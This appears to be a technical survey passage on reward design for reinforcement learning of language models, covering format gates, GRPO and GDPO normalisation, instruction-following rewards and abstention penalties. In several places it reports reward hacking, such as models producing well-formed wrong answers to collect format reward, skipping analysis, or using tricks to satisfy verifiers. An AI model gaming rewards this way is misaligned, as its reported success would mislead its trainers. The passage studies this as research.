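Other designs penalize malformed output more than a wrong answer. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model, Branch-and-Rethink, to decide which of two responses is better. The model first chooses a few criteria and notes possible problems, then rereads the responses with those in mind. The reward is 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one, and −100 for malformed output. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) gives malformed output a compliance reward of −2.0, compared with at most 0.5 for a response in the right format, and also withholds a separate format point.

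| Response | Equal sum | 0.9 and 0.1 | Gate at 0 | Penalty of −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formed | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −10 |
| Right, malformed | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −100 |
| Wrong, malformed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |

The weighted sum and the gate give different rewards only when the answer is right but the format is wrong. Even then, the rewards are the same if the verifier cannot find an answer outside its required place, because the response earns nothing for correctness under either scheme.

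Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, distinguish two degrees of broken output. Their model alternates between ordinary reasoning and formal checks that an interpreter runs, so it can fail in more ways than a model that only writes text. The reward is

$$R(y)=\begin{cases}-\gamma W & \text{fatal error}\\ -\beta W & \text{malformed output}\\ R_{\text{struct}}(y)+R_{\text{logic}}(y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

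where $W$ is the weight of correctness and $\gamma > \beta > 0$. Fatal errors include timeouts, repetition loops and excessive tool calls. Malformed output includes responses with no closing tag, no extractable answer or far too much text. A valid response gets a base bonus $\alpha$, minus deductions for undefined tags and for tool calls beyond a limit. It then gets $W$ for a right answer, less a deduction for length, or $-W$ for a wrong one.

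Cao and colleagues rank format above correctness, but their formula guarantees this only for some values of $\beta$. Ignoring the deductions, a well-formed wrong answer scores $\alpha - W$, and malformed output scores less than that only if $\beta > 1 - \alpha/W$. With $W = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta$ would have to exceed 0.9. If it were lower, a model that failed a hard problem would score higher with malformed output than with a well-formed wrong answer.

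### Why a small format weight can still dominate

A format reward with a weight of 0.1 is usually too small to outweigh correctness in a group with both right and wrong answers. When every rollout is wrong, however, only the format reward varies. If two of four rollouts are well formed, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the format reward had a weight of 1.

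*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradient of the training objective. When a well-formed wrong answer gets a higher reward than a malformed one, the model tends to exploit the reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format. Equal weights and gates that give 0.1 for format both reward well-formed wrong answers in this way.

*Magistral* limits the effect by subtracting the group's mean reward but dividing by a standard deviation taken over a larger batch. In the all-wrong group above, the rewards then lie 0.05 from their mean. In a group where all four rollouts are well formed and two are right, they lie 0.45 from it. Dividing both by the same standard deviation preserves that ninefold difference. Another option is to normalise the format and correctness rewards separately.

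### Strict checks and weak base models

Without format checks, a model may stop reasoning. When Jiao and colleagues removed the checks, Branch-and-Rethink learned to skip its analysis and give only a verdict, and it scored lower than the full method on benchmarks for reward models. The task probably encouraged this shortcut, because a blind guess between two responses is right about half the time, while a guess at a numerical answer rarely is. Jiao and colleagues also argue that without the checks, the reward cannot distinguish bad reasoning from bad formatting, which slows learning.

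The strongest evidence against strict checks comes from base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems each. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. Training with this reward raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 10.6 to 22.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.3 to 55.2 for Qwen2.5-7B.

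They then tried a reward of −1 for any response that did not follow the required format, such as putting the final answer in a box. Llama's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models cannot follow the format at first, so the penalty applies to correct solutions. A right answer without a box gets −1 and a wrong answer in a box gets 0, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely relative to the right one. This explains Llama's collapse better than Qwen's decline, because Qwen already followed the format. The penalty was also as large as the reward for a correct answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a 0.1 bonus.

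A model can learn the format without a separate reward for it. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), the verifier compares only the text between the answer tags with the reference, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A response without answer tags gets 0, so the correctness reward also enforces the format. With a suitable prompt, the base model already produced the right format with high probability, and it became more reliable early in training. In preliminary experiments, more complicated rewards brought no benefit and left room for reward hacking.

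*Magistral* also improved despite an explicit gate. Reinforcement learning alone raised its larger model's score on the 2024 AIME by nearly 50%. That model started from Mistral Medium 3, which was far more capable than the base models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The team had also cut its mathematics problems from 699,000 to 38,000, removing those that were too easy, that no attempt solved, or whose reference answers looked wrong. The gate scored a malformed response only 0.1 below a well-formed wrong one, although a right answer in the wrong format lost the full 1.0.

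These results suggest basing the strictness of the format reward on how often the starting model already produces the format. If it usually does, a gate discards few correct answers. If it rarely does, a designer can use a simpler prompt, as Zeng and colleagues did for their weaker models, or show the model examples of the format.

### How much of the improvement is format

When the total reward includes a format reward, it can rise without any gain in problem solving. Yu and colleagues report runs in which the reward kept rising while benchmark accuracy fell. Format made up at most 0.1 of their reward, so overfitting to the training problems may also have contributed.

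Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, examined the effect of format more directly. Hou used OLMo 2 1B, a base model with 1 billion parameters, and the school-level word problems of GSM8K. Before any training, Hou tried three prompts on the 1,319 test questions, sampling the answers at random. The first prompt contained only the question and a request for a boxed answer. The second described the think and answer tags in almost the same words as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's template. The third added three worked examples to that description.

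| Prompt | Correct | Well formed | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.23% | 17.4% | 273 |
| Tags described | 0.08% | 62.6% | 97 |
| Tags described, three examples | 18.27% | 94.2% | 108 |

When the prompt described the tags but gave no examples, the model often produced the tags but almost never an answer. One response repeated the question, and another put fragments of HTML inside the tags. If the reward were the sum of correctness and format, weighted equally, these responses would average about 0.63, nearly all of it from format. Raising the share of well-formed responses to 97% would raise the average to 0.97, even if the model solved no more problems than before.

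A correctness reward would rarely provide a training signal under that prompt. Hou calculates that 99.4% of groups of eight would contain no right answer, so 200 training steps would yield about 40 useful groups out of 6,400. With the three examples, about 80% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. *Magistral* also reports that training was sensitive to the prompt. Telling the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" made its output more varied, which helped it explore.

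In Hou's main runs, which started from the three-example prompt, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 21.4% to 47.0% with one random seed and from 22.9% to 50.3% with another. The share of well-formed responses fell from about 98% to 93%, so better formatting cannot explain the gain. With the question-only prompt, accuracy in one run rose from zero to 8.9% while the share of boxed answers rose from 23% to 69%, and accuracy in the other run reached only 1.3%. In these runs, the model seems to have learned the format first and then some arithmetic.

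Hou also trained the model to follow the format without checking its answers. The prompt ended with an opening think tag, so the reward was 1 if the response contained a closing think tag followed by an opening answer tag, and later a closing answer tag. After 80 steps, 97% of responses were well formed, and test accuracy had risen from 18.3% to 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other. Training with the exact verifier raised accuracy to 44.4%, so the format reward alone produced 30% and 16% of that gain.

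Better formatting explains little of even that smaller gain. The share of well-formed responses rose by only about three points, from 94.2%. If the additional well-formed responses were correct as often as the others, accuracy would have risen by about half a point, but it rose by four to eight points.

A more likely cause is that training made the model's output less random. Before training, the model answered 42.3% of held-out questions correctly when it always chose the most probable next token, but only 21.4% when it sampled. Any training that concentrates probability on the model's most probable tokens could narrow that gap. This may also explain part of the gain from the exact verifier. When the model always chose the most probable token, 80 training steps with that verifier raised held-out accuracy by only about 10 points, to 52.6%. Hou did not test this explanation, and the run with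 the exact verifier used a single seed.

The same format check barely helped in choosing among finished answers. Hou sampled 32 responses to each of 512 questions and used different verifiers to select one. Selecting with a perfect verifier gave a right answer for 77.2% of the questions. Selecting with the format check gave one for 21.3%, barely more than the 20.9% expected from a single sample. A format check provides little basis for choosing among responses when almost all of them are well formed.

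Hou's first validation curves showed none of this because the software had reused the training reward to measure validation accuracy. For the format-only runs, it reported the format rate, close to 100%, as accuracy at all 80 steps. Hou then scored every run with the exact verifier, regardless of the reward used in training.

Format-only rewards have also raised the scores of larger models. Shao and colleagues included them in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), along with the random rewards described earlier. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on standard mathematics benchmarks even when the reward depended only on format or favoured wrong answers. The paper suggests that such training makes the model retrieve memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which fits this account.

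Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gupta and Joshi also cite work that found such gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on leaked test answers, in which the prompt draws out useful behaviour that the model already has and some of the random updates happen to strengthen it. The paper trained an OLMo 2 model with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens, and the effect differed according to whether the questions came with a mathematics instruction. A format reward could work in the same way, which would fit the gains in Hou's format-only runs.

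## Combining correctness, compliance and format in one reward

Each rollout on the jar question gets three scores, for correctness, compliance and format, but GRPO needs a single number. A designer can grade the rest of the response only if it passes the format check, as *Magistral* does. Correctness and compliance are harder to combine, because the user wants both and a model can easily deliver one without the other.

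Let $c$ be the correctness reward and $o$ the compliance reward, each 0 or 1. A weighted sum, $w_c c + w_o o$, rewards correctness and compliance separately. A product, $c \times o$, is nonzero only when both are 1. A gated reward, $c + c\,o$, gives 1 for a correct answer and 2 if that answer also follows the instruction. When a prompt has several instructions, $o$ can instead be the fraction that the response follows, which gives partial credit.

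The table shows the GRPO advantages for a group of four rollouts, one for each combination of right or wrong and compliant or not.

| Answer text | Equal sum | Product | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shop has 107 jars | +1.41 | +1.73 | +1.10 | +1.51 |
| The shop has 107 jars | 0 | −0.58 | +0.88 | +0.30 |
| the shop has 102 jars | 0 | −0.58 | −0.88 | −0.90 |
| The shop has 102 jars | −1.41 | −0.58 | −1.10 | −0.90 |

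The equal sum moves the model towards responses that are both correct and compliant and away from those that are neither, but in this group it gives a right answer with a capital letter the same reward as a wrong answer in lowercase. The product gives a right answer with one capital letter zero, the same as a response that fails both checks. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the model learns mostly to answer correctly, and a capital letter lowers a right answer's advantage by only 0.22. The gate ranks right answers above wrong ones and uses compliance only to separate the right ones. The model therefore can't earn the compliance reward on problems it can't solve, but it also learns nothing about compliance from them.

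The stricter rules need a more capable model. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and compliant 20% of the time, independently. Only 4% of its responses are both, so under the product, all the rewards are identical in 72% of groups of eight, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The share is 17% under the gate and 3% under the equal sum. But many of the extra groups that are usable under the equal sum contain no right answer, so the model learns only compliance from them.

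### Adding up the instructions: IF-RLVR

Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, call their training recipe IF-RLVR. Its reward for a prompt with $n$ instructions is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the verifier's result for instruction $i$, $m_i$ is a multiplier and $w_i$ is a weight. If all the multipliers and weights are 1, $R$ is the number of instructions obeyed. GRPO gives the same advantages for that number as for the fraction, because dividing every reward in a group by $n$ changes nothing. The formula has no term for whether the response answers the request, and the quality of the answers fell during training.

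The team took prompts from Tülu 3's training data and attached one or more instructions to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. The instructions came from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones written for training, none of which appear in IFBench. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt.

Training on prompts with up to five or six instructions gave better results on IFEval and IFBench than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three instructions and IFBench prompts at most two. The recipe's partial credit probably makes prompts with that many instructions usable. If a model follows each of six instructions half the time, independently, only one response in 64 follows them all, and 78% of groups of 16 responses would contain no such response. An all-or-nothing reward would be zero for every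 response in those groups.

Training on more varied instructions also helped. The team used all 29 new instruction types and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own. The IFEval score was highest with the full set, while the IFBench score depended much less on the number of IFEval types. Using a wider range of numbers in the training instructions than in the test worked as well as matching the test's range, and often better. IFEval scores fell most when the team left out the length or keyword instructions, and barely changed when it left out those on letter case.

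| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before its own RLVR | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

After training, the base models scored higher on IFBench than the models that had already been through post-training. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to reasoning, since the base models were prompted to reason and could write up to 10,240 tokens, against 2,048 in the standard set-up. But the starting point and the reasoning changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The base runs also produced models with narrow skills, and the one trained from Qwen2.5-7B scored only 15.3 on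 the GSM8K math benchmark.

The team also tested whether the gains came from the verifiers alone or from using them in reinforcement learning. They used the same prompts and checking functions to build pairs of compliant and non-compliant responses, then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more probable than the worse one. Starting from the Tülu 3 model in the table, DPO reached 79.7 on IFEval and GRPO reached 89.7. The gap was much smaller on IFBench, where DPO scored 29.3 and GRPO scored 30.6.

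### Normalising each reward before adding

Adding the rewards before computing the advantage discards information. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) proved that if the other rollouts in a group stay fixed, a rollout's GRPO advantage depends only on the sum of its rewards. They trained image-captioning models with continuous scores for accuracy, coverage and language, so the problem is not limited to rewards of 0 and 1.

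Dividing by the standard deviation discards more information. Suppose two rollouts are scored with two binary rewards, and the first rollout fails both checks. If the second passes one check, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2 but the advantages are still −1 and +1, so the update is no stronger for satisfying two requirements than for satisfying one.

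Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed a remedy called group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO). It normalises each reward within the group, and only then applies the weights and adds the results:

$$A_j=\sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is rollout $j$'s score on reward $k$. A last step normalises the totals across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not enlarge the updates. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

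In the two-rollout example, GDPO still gives −1 and +1 when one rollout passes one check, but −2 and +2 when it passes both. In larger groups, GDPO can also separate rollouts with equal totals. Suppose one of four rollouts is right but has a capital letter, two are wrong but lowercase, and one fails both checks. GRPO gives the first three +0.58 each. GDPO gives the right answer +0.73 and the lowercase wrong answers +0.42, because only one rollout was right while two were lowercase.

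GDPO does not separate every tie. In the four-rollout table above, half the answers are right and half are compliant, so GDPO gives +2, 0, 0 and −2, and a right answer with a capital letter still ties with a wrong one in lowercase. With equal weights, GDPO also gives zero advantages in a group of three that Liu and colleagues cite, where two rollouts pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. They write that the advantages would be non-zero, but by their formula the two normalised rewards are opposites and cancel.

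A clearer benefit of GDPO is that a reward with a small weight has only a small effect. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which trains language-model agents with an extra reward for predictions, shows that GRPO's normalisation can cancel the weight on such a reward. In its runs, advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9. GRPO's normalisation also cancelled the format weight of 0.1 in the all-wrong group discussed earlier. GDPO applies the weight after normalising, so that group would get advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 instead of +1 and −1, before the batch step.

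### GDPO on tool calling and mathematics

The tool-calling experiment trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 requests. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 according to how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched a reference. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B correct format | 3B accuracy | 3B correct format |
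|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Omitting the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish totals of 1 and 2 in the two-rollout example, but in practice the smaller model never learned the format. This is likely because the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward's, and without the division, differences in the format reward were not scaled up in groups where correctness barely varied.

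In the mathematics experiment, each response received a reward of 1 for a right answer and another 1 for being at most 4,000 tokens long. Models trained with GDPO exceeded the limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons (three models on five benchmarks). Their accuracy was higher in ten comparisons, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong where accuracy is concerned. On AIME, all three models were less accurate after training with either method than before. Qwen3 4B's accuracy, for example, fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and 56.9% with GDPO, while the share of its responses over the limit fell from 71.3% to 2.5% and 0.1% respectively.

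The length reward was easy to earn. In the runs on the smallest model, both methods earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Liu and colleagues then tried two ways to put correctness first. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, as the AIME results for that approach show.

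| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, GDPO beat the starting model and still kept most responses short. The gate raised AIME accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO, while switching from GRPO to GDPO raised it by 2.9 points without the gate and 4.4 with it. The two gains were similar in size and roughly additive. Some of the gain from gating must come from the extra tokens, since the gated models exceeded the length limit far more often. The gate also made the effects of the reward weights more predictable, with lower length weights steadily increasing the number of long responses.

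### Limits of separate normalisation

Normalising each reward separately can give too much weight to a reward that the model already gets on most rollouts. Suppose the model is told to answer in lowercase, and two of four rollouts are correct. Three rollouts follow the instruction, and the one that doesn't is correct. GDPO gives that rollout −1.73 for compliance and −0.73 in total, while each incorrect lowercase rollout gets −0.42 in total. The update therefore discourages a correct answer more than an incorrect one, whereas GRPO scores them the same.

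*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the reward's average over the batch, as a fraction of its possible range, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. If compliance averages 95%, correctness averages 50% and $\gamma$ is 1, the weights become 0.05 and 0.5. The right answer with a capital letter then gets +0.41 and the wrong answers get −0.47. In mathematics training, this correction gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, though each configuration was trained only once.

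Which reward saturates first depends on the task. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the length reward saturated before the correctness reward. *SAW* (2026), which also proposes weights that change during training, found that on tool calling under GRPO, the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing. A designer who fixes the weights in advance has to guess this order.

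GDPO's advantage over GRPO has also been inconsistent in other researchers' experiments. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four coding models on seven rewards, including format, valid syntax, passing every test and speed. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
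| 1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

CorrGRPO adds the rewards first, as GRPO does, so two rollouts with the same total still tie. But it divides by a number based on how strongly the rewards correlate, regardless of their scale. Its lead over GDPO suggests that, on this task, separating tied rollouts matters less than setting how much each group counts.

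*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practitioners' training logs, gives the most negative assessment of GDPO. Four variants of GDPO failed to beat a single reward that counted the auxiliary rewards only when the answer was correct. The authors attribute the plain version's failure to dilution, because correctness was only one of the five rewards it normalised. This is weak evidence against GDPO, since one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory. But their advice to make the other rewards conditional on correctness agrees with Liu and colleagues' results, in which doing so improved AIME accuracy under both algorithms.

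### Instructions with an order or a condition

Using a sum or fraction assumes that each instruction makes sense by itself. That isn't true of a prompt such as "first write an outline, then summarise it, then translate the summary", because the translation is of little use if the summary is missing. *LSRIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training set of about 38,500 prompts that distinguishes three instruction structures, with a different reward for each.

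When instructions apply in parallel, the reward is the fraction obeyed. When they form a sequence, every failed step halves the credit for each step after it:

$$R_{\text{seq}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \prod_{j<i}\gamma^{\,1-v_j}, \qquad \gamma=0.5$$

If the model skips the outline but passes the other two checks, it earns (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33, compared with 0.67 under a plain average. If it fails only the translation, it still earns 0.67, so early mistakes lower the reward more than late ones. Ren and colleagues chose 0.5 because smaller values lowered the reward too much.

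For a conditional instruction, the verifier tests the condition, then scores only the branch that applies. If the jar prompt asked for lowercase when the total is above 100 and capitals otherwise, "the shop has 107 jars" would earn 1 because only the lowercase rule applies. The verifier tests the condition on the response, so a model that wrongly calculated 98 jars could earn the same reward by answering in capitals. A condition that depends on the answer therefore also needs a correctness check.

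Code checks the hard constraints and a trained 7-billion-parameter model checks the soft ones. Training with GRPO raised the IFEval scores of all six models tested, from 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B to 25.2 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest. An ablation on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model measures how much of the gain depends on the structured reward.

| Training of Distill-Qwen-7B | IFEval | CFBench | AIME 2024 |
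|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 | 53.4 |
| Full method | 71.5 | 47.0 | 55.1 |
| Plain average for every structure | 68.6 | 42.0 | 52.4 |
| No sequential prompts | 69.9 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| No conditional prompts | 69.7 | 44.0 | 51.6 |

Training with the plain average as the reward still gains 6.9 of the 9.8 points on IFEval and 6 of the 11 on CFBench. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on these prompts, and the structured reward adds a smaller amount. Ren and colleagues also found that scoring each constraint separately did better on both benchmarks than giving the whole instruction a single score, which supports partial credit over an all-or-nothing rule.

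### Multiplying compliance by correctness

Most of the IF-RLVR and LSRIF prompts are open-ended requests with no reference answer, so gating compliance behind correctness requires a substitute for the answer check. *PARIF* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "correctness proxy", the product of two judgments by Qwen3-32B: whether the response is free of known tricks for satisfying verifiers, scored 0 or 1, and how well it answers the question, scored from 0 to 1. The judge receives the original question without the added instructions, so that it assesses the answer alone.

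Training has two stages. The first uses 16,000 general prompts with instructions that code can check, and multiplies the proxy by a weighted average of the checks:

$$R_{\text{I}}=\text{Cor}(y)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i v_i$$

Here $\text{Cor}(y)$ is the proxy for response $y$, and $m$ is the number of instructions. The weight $\lambda_i$ is 1 if no rollout in the group follows instruction $i$ and falls steadily to 0.7 if all of them do, so harder instructions get more weight. A lowercase response that is unrelated to jars gets zero reward, no matter how many instructions it follows.

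The second stage drops partial credit. It uses the product rule from the start of this section, multiplying the correctness score by every check, so one broken instruction makes the reward zero. It trains on 5,000 general prompts with soft constraints and 5,000 mathematics problems that each have one checkable instruction. The mathematics problems are like the jar question, and comparison with the reference answer replaces the proxy for them. Running this stage second addresses the product rule's main weakness, because the model has already learned to follow many instructions before it must follow all of them to get any reward.

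Stage two also computes separate advantages for the reasoning and the final answer. The answer's reward is the product above. The reasoning's reward is that product multiplied by the average probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens after its reasoning. Mu and colleagues use this probability to measure whether the answer follows from the reasoning. In a group where every rollout passes, the answer advantages are zero but the reasoning advantages are not, because normalisation turns even small differences in this probability into full-sized advantages.

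| Model | Instructions: before | Stage one | Stage two | General: before | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.2 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1 | 56.5 | 58.3 | 52.2 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 | 73.0 | 71.6 | 74.1 |

The columns give averages over six instruction-following benchmarks and six general ones, which include mathematics, coding and writing. Stage one improved compliance but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 74.3 to 68.4. Stage two brought it back to 74.5. On the 2025 AIME, the model's score fell from 67.3 to 60.1 in stage one and recovered only to 65.1 in stage two.

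Skipping stage one lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on four selected benchmarks from 59.9 to 56.9. Its IFBench score fell from 39.1 to 33.3, while its 2024 AIME score rose slightly. This supports starting with partial credit, although the model that skipped stage one also trained on 16,000 fewer prompts. Replacing the judge changed the average less, to 58.3 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 59.5 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

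The separate reward for reasoning seems to contribute less than Mu and colleagues suggest. They give an average of 56.4 for training without it, which would make its contribution 3.5 points, but the four scores they list for that run average 58.6, which would make it about 1.3. The IFBench score was slightly higher without it. The results show that a reward tying compliance to correctness can improve both, but none of the ablations removes the correctness proxy, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from tying the two together.

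## How the size of a penalty enters the update

Penalties in the reward schemes described so far range from a lost format bonus of 0.1 to the −100 that Branch-and-Rethink gives malformed output. Increasing the penalty for one kind of failure, to make the model avoid it more than another, often changes nothing under GRPO. The effect depends on how many different reward values appear in a group and on how the algorithm uses the group's mean and standard deviation.

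### Two reward values

Suppose every rollout in a group gets a reward of $a$ if it passes and $b$ if it fails, with $a > b$. If a fraction $p$ of the group passes, the mean reward is $\mu = pa + (1-p)b$, and the two rewards lie at these distances from it:

$$a-\mu=(1-p)(a-b), \qquad b-\mu=-p(a-b)$$

The variance is the average squared distance:

$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)^2(a-b)^2+(1-p)p^2(a-b)^2 = p(1-p)(a-b)^2$$

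Dividing each distance by $\sigma$ cancels $a-b$, which leaves

$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Neither reward appears in the result. In the first jar example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 gave advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Rewards of 1, −3, −3 and −3 have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.73. Their distances from the mean are 3 and −1, and dividing these by the standard deviation gives +1.73 and −0.58 again.

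*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives the same two formulas for rewards of 1 and 0. *ViRA* (2026), which trains agents to work with very high-resolution images, proves more generally that GRPO's advantages stay the same if every reward in a group is multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same constant. Such a change can turn any pair of reward values into any other pair in the same order, so when there are only two values, their sizes don't affect the advantages.

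### How the pass rate weights successes and failures

The formulas do treat successes and failures differently, but the pass rate determines the difference. These are the advantages in a group of eight:

| Rollouts that pass | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The positive and negative advantages always have equal total magnitude, so the rarer outcome gets more weight per rollout. If a model breaks the lowercase rule in seven of eight responses, each violation gets an advantage of −0.38. If it breaks the rule in only one of eight, that violation gets −2.65, seven times as much. The penalty for a capital letter therefore grows during training as violations become rarer, even though the reward stays the same.

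A tiny difference in reward can produce a large negative advantage. *ViRA* points out that if one response in a group of $N$ scores below the others, which all score the same, its advantage is $-\sqrt{N-1}$, however small the gap. If twelve responses are all correct and one loses 0.01 for a capital letter, that response gets an advantage of −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1.

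### Adding a third outcome

The size of a penalty starts to matter when a group contains three different rewards. Suppose the model may also decline to answer, which is called abstention, and the rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-L$ for a wrong answer. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the advantages are:

| $L$ | Correct | Abstains | Each wrong answer |
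|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |
| 9 | +1.10 | +0.89 | −1.00 |

With a penalty of $L=1$, the rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1. Their mean is −0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.829, so abstention gets a normalized reward of 0.25/0.829 = 0.30, and the update encourages it. With no penalty, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, and the update discourages both.

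Raising $L$ from 1 to 9 hardly changes the advantage of the wrong answers, which goes from −0.90 to −1.00, but it lowers the correct answer's advantage by 0.41 and raises abstention's by 0.59. As $L$ grows further, both approach +1, so the update distinguishes less and less between answering correctly and abstaining.

This happens because all the rewards in a group share one mean and one standard deviation. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed the same coupling in real training data. When a model graded the same responses twice, a change in one response's score shifted the advantages of the whole group. Summed rewards can also produce more than two totals, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling one of the rewards in a sum can reverse which of two responses GRPO favours.

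### When answering pays

If a model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $q - (1-q)L$ on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only if

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is 0 for $L=0$, 50% for $L=1$, 75% for $L=3$ and 90% for $L=9$.

This ratio is the only thing the designer can choose. Let the three rewards be $c$ for a correct answer, $m$ for abstaining and $w$ for a wrong answer, with $c > m > w$. Subtracting $m$ from all three and dividing by $c-m$ leaves the advantages unchanged and turns the rewards into 1, 0 and $-L$, where

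$$L=\frac{m-w}{c-m}, \qquad \frac{L}{1+L}=\frac{m-w}{c-w}$$

Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 are equivalent to 1, 0 and −1, so they set the threshold at 50% even though none of them is negative. Rewards of 2, 1 and −2 are equivalent to 1, 0 and −3.

The threshold also determines the sign of abstention's advantage. Abstaining earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative, which happens when the share of correct answers among the attempts is below $L/(1+L)$. In the example group, one of three attempts is correct, so the update encourages abstention if $L$ is above 0.5 and discourages it if $L$ is below that.

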